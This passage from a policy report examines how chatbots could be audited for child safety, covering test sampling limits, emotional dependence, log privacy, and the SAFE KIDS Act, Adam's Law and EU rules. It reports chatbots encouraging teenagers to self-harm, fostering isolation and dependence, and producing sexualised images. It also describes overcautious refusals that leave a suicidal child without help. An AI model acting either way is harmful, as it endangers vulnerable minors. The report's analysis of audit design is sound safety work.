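If minors had a million similar conversations with the chatbot, up to about 1,000 could still go wrong. To lower that limit to ten, the auditor would need to test about 300,000 conversations and find no failures.

The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the auditor drew all 3,000 from 100 scenarios, and every conversation in a scenario turned out the same way, the audit would have only 100 independent results. The highest plausible failure rate would then be about 3%, not 0.1%.

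These limits hardly matter for the worst products. A chatbot that failed a quarter of the time would pass 20 independent tests in a row only about three times in a thousand. Even a small audit could therefore already expose a bad chatbot, but it would not reliably distinguish a good one from a very good one.

### Dependence that builds over months

A teenager can get through twenty exchanges in perhaps half an hour, but a child may talk to a companion app every day for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

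Testing at that length means an auditor can run far fewer tests. The 3,000 conversations above, at 20 exchanges each, total 60,000 exchanges. A teenager who has 50 exchanges a day with a chatbot has 1,500 in a month, so the same number of exchanges would cover only 40 simulated months. If all 40 went well, the share of such months that go badly could still be as high as 7%.

A simulated teenager also cannot become attached to a chatbot, so an auditor can only measure whether the chatbot invites attachment, for instance by discouraging a child from seeing friends. Mock and colleagues found that more than 90% of the chatbots failed more often on emotional dependence when the simulated teenager turned down outside help. A child who refuses to talk to anybody else may therefore get the replies most likely to reinforce that refusal.

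To learn whether children become dependent, somebody has to study real children. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on how the respondents remembered and understood what the chatbot said. The review also describes a long-term study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. If Northgate's heaviest teenage users were also its unhappiest, an auditor could not conclude that the chatbot had made them unhappy.

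Northgate's own experiments might be better evidence. Technology companies often give a new feature to a random half of their users and compare the two halves. If Northgate did this with long-term memory, and the sixteen-year-olds who had it spent two more hours a week chatting after midnight than those who didn't, the memory would almost certainly be the cause. A law could give auditors the right to see such results, including results for features the company kept because they increased use.

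### The privacy cost of reading the conversations

Chat logs hold the most direct evidence, but reading them could change what children write. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That" (2026)*, which examines how child safety experts judge chatbots, notes that children may withhold sensitive information if nobody can assure them of confidentiality. A boy who learns that strangers might read his conversations may stop mentioning suicide, and his messages would then no longer show the chatbot or the auditor that he needed help.

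Software could search the conversations first, but people would still have to check what it flagged. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain a harmful reply, and the software flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so people would have to read nearly 11,000 private conversations to confirm the 900 harmful ones.

Northgate's safety staff could do most of that reading, and the auditor could recheck a small random sample with names removed. This would let outsiders read about fewer children, but the auditor would rely on Northgate to draw the sample honestly.

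### The SAFE KIDS Act

On June 23, 2026, Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *SAFE KIDS Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would require child safety audits (Office of Senator John Curtis, *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, 2026). It would apply to anyone who offers a general chatbot to users in the United States, regardless of company size, so Fernlight would have to comply.

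Companies would have to treat every user as a child unless they had verified that the user was an adult. They would have to assess the risks to children before launching a chatbot or materially changing it, and every year. They would then have to take reasonable steps against each risk and publish a child safety policy describing the assessment process, the risks it found, the safeguards and the parental settings. Unlike the KIDS Act's chatbot rules, the bill covers severe psychological harm, including depression and eating disorders.

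A company would pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor would check compliance with the whole act and judge whether the company had assessed the risks properly and responded in proportion. The auditor would need experience in AI and child development. The auditor would run tests with controlled accounts and could not demand children's real conversations for them. Evidence about how well safeguards work in practice would have to be anonymous and aggregated.

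Another clause bars companies from sharing data from their crisis-response systems with any third party, except to send crisis notifications. Read literally, this could stop Northgate from telling its auditor even how often the chatbot had referred children to a hotline. An exception for anonymous totals would solve the problem.

The rule on auditors' independence is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's but may be unworkable. It disqualifies an auditor who has received money from any chatbot provider in the past three years or who receives any during the audit, yet the company has to pay for the audit. If Northgate paid its auditor afterwards, that auditor could not start another audit of any company for three years. The rule would also exclude any accounting firm that had recently done paid work for Google or Microsoft, since both offer chatbots. A common fund like the one in Gujarat could remove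 the contradiction if the bill made clear that payments from it did not count.

The company would have 90 days after the audit to send a report to the FTC. The FTC would then have 90 days to post a short summary, and the company would have the same 90 days to publish its own, with redactions. Parents might wait six months after the audit for an account of a chatbot that had since changed several times. The full report would stay confidential, and the bill would not require companies to follow the report's recommendations.

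The FTC could seek $1,000 per violation for each affected user if a company failed to maintain a required safeguard. If Northgate's crisis referrals did not work for 100,000 minors, the company could owe $100 million. The FTC could seek $10,000 instead of $1,000 for wilful sexual exploitation or wilfully false information. The bill gives families no new right to sue, but complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits under other laws. State laws that are at least as protective as the bill would remain in force.

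The bill's protection against dependence is weaker than it first appears. It forbids companies to knowingly or recklessly offer children a chatbot whose output is designed to isolate them from family and friends, but only as one of several examples in a clause about output that would lead a child to think the chatbot was human. Fernlight could argue that the clause does not apply because its characters always admit to being AI. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*.

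### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

Much of the SAFE KIDS Act's wording on audits appears in an earlier California proposal. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had each planned a ballot measure on chatbots and children, and they merged the two on January 9, 2026 (Common Sense Media, 2026). Common Sense's original version would have let individuals sue, but the merged measure left enforcement to the state attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

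The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (2026)* would have required companies to pay for a yearly audit. Auditors would have used controlled test accounts and had no access to minors' real conversations. The attorney general would have received the full reports in confidence, and the public would have seen short summaries. The measure's main weakness was that it defined severe harm as only significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A company could therefore have left depression out of its risk assessment, although the measure did require reasonable steps against emotional dependence.

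In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure. It objected that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that a company accused of harming children should not write the rules. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort, and legislators built on its framework in two bills, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

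One of those bills, SB 1119, became Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. The legislature passed it by votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). Governor Newsom signed it, with OpenAI's support, on September 10 (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The table uses the final text on CalMatters (2026).

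| | Ballot measure | SAFE KIDS Act | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Halted | Referred to committee | Enacted; most duties begin July 2027 |
| Psychological harm in risk assessments | No | Yes, if severe | Yes, if severe |
| Audits | Yearly | Yearly | By 2029, then every two years |
| Who gets the full report | Attorney general | FTC | Attorney general, only on request and for cause |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 per violation, $10,000 if wilful | $1,000 per violation per user, $10,000 for some wilful violations | $5,000 per child, $15,000 if intentional |
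| New right for families to sue | No | No | Yes, for actual harm from some violations |

Adam's Law is the strongest of the three on lawsuits but probably the weakest on audits. In late June, the bill still required yearly audits under rules from the attorney general, who would have received every report. The final law requires less frequent audits and exempts companies with revenue below $500 million until 2032, an exemption that would probably cover Fernlight. However, it requires an extra audit before a major change if the company's own assessment shows the change increases the risk to children.

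The audit also focuses on whether the company has set up and followed suitable policies. The auditor must describe the company's tests of its safeguards but need not run any. An auditor could therefore complete the audit without, for example, opening an account as a fourteen-year-old.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to a working general framework that includes children. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to children's rights and to minors' physical and mental well-being. Each year they must pay for an independent audit and publish the report. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments,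 or negative.

Regulators still investigate companies that have gone through these audits. The law had required yearly audits of TikTok since 2024, but in February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay could harm its users, including minors. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer, so it doesn't prove that the auditors missed a fault. But it shows that the Commission did not treat the audits as a substitute for its own investigation.

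The act can cover a chatbot that is part of a designated platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building the chatbot Grok into its service, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. A stand-alone chatbot faces the strictest duties only if the Commission designates it. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million. Late that year, the Commission was considering whether to designate it. Fernlight would not face those duties if it had fewer than 45 million EU users, however many of them were children.

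### How safe is safe enough

Once an auditor has measured a failure rate, somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act would accept a catastrophic risk if a model's benefits outweighed it. That standard would be too lenient for harm to children, even if it counted only benefits to children. Suppose Northgate's chatbot persuades 5,000 suicidal teenagers a year to call a crisis line and encourages 50 others to hurt themselves. Teenagers as a group are better off with the chatbot, but if a cheap filter would protect 40 of the 50, Northgate should still have to add it.

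A fixed minimum avoids this trade-off. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual interactions with them. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he feared it could lead to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. The limits of sampling support his concern, because no number of clean tests can show that a chatbot is incapable of a harmful reply. A cautious company might therefore exclude everyone under 18.

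Adam's Law asks for "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of harmful behaviours. Industry groups objected to another part of the bill, which defines psychological harm by its effect on a "reasonable child". Their *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) argued that children vary too much for auditors to predict how a hypothetical child would react. This is a good objection to making auditors judge harm, but a weaker one if they judge the chatbot's replies. An auditor does not need to predict a child's reaction to see that a chatbot has explained how to hide cuts from a parent.

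A workable minimum could combine the two approaches. A regulator would set a standard test and a maximum failure rate, and the company would also have to take any reasonable precaution that would reduce harm further. Legislators may not want to publish a permitted rate of harmful replies to suicidal children, although every chatbot that children can use gives such replies at some rate, even without a legal limit.

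The test would also have to count unhelpful refusals as failures. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* criticises existing tests for relying heavily on refusals. A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever a child mentioned suicide would never give dangerous advice, but it would leave the child without help when they most needed it. A chatbot can also answer too readily. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, two chatbots gave fictional teenagers lists of advice about eating and weight without asking about their circumstances.

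Nobody can yet set a defensible maximum for emotional dependence, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of it a chatbot causes. Limits on design are more practical for now. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot's long-term memory is normally off for minors, a session lasts no more than an hour, and only a parent can change these settings. An auditor could quickly check these limits, although nobody knows how much dependence they will prevent.
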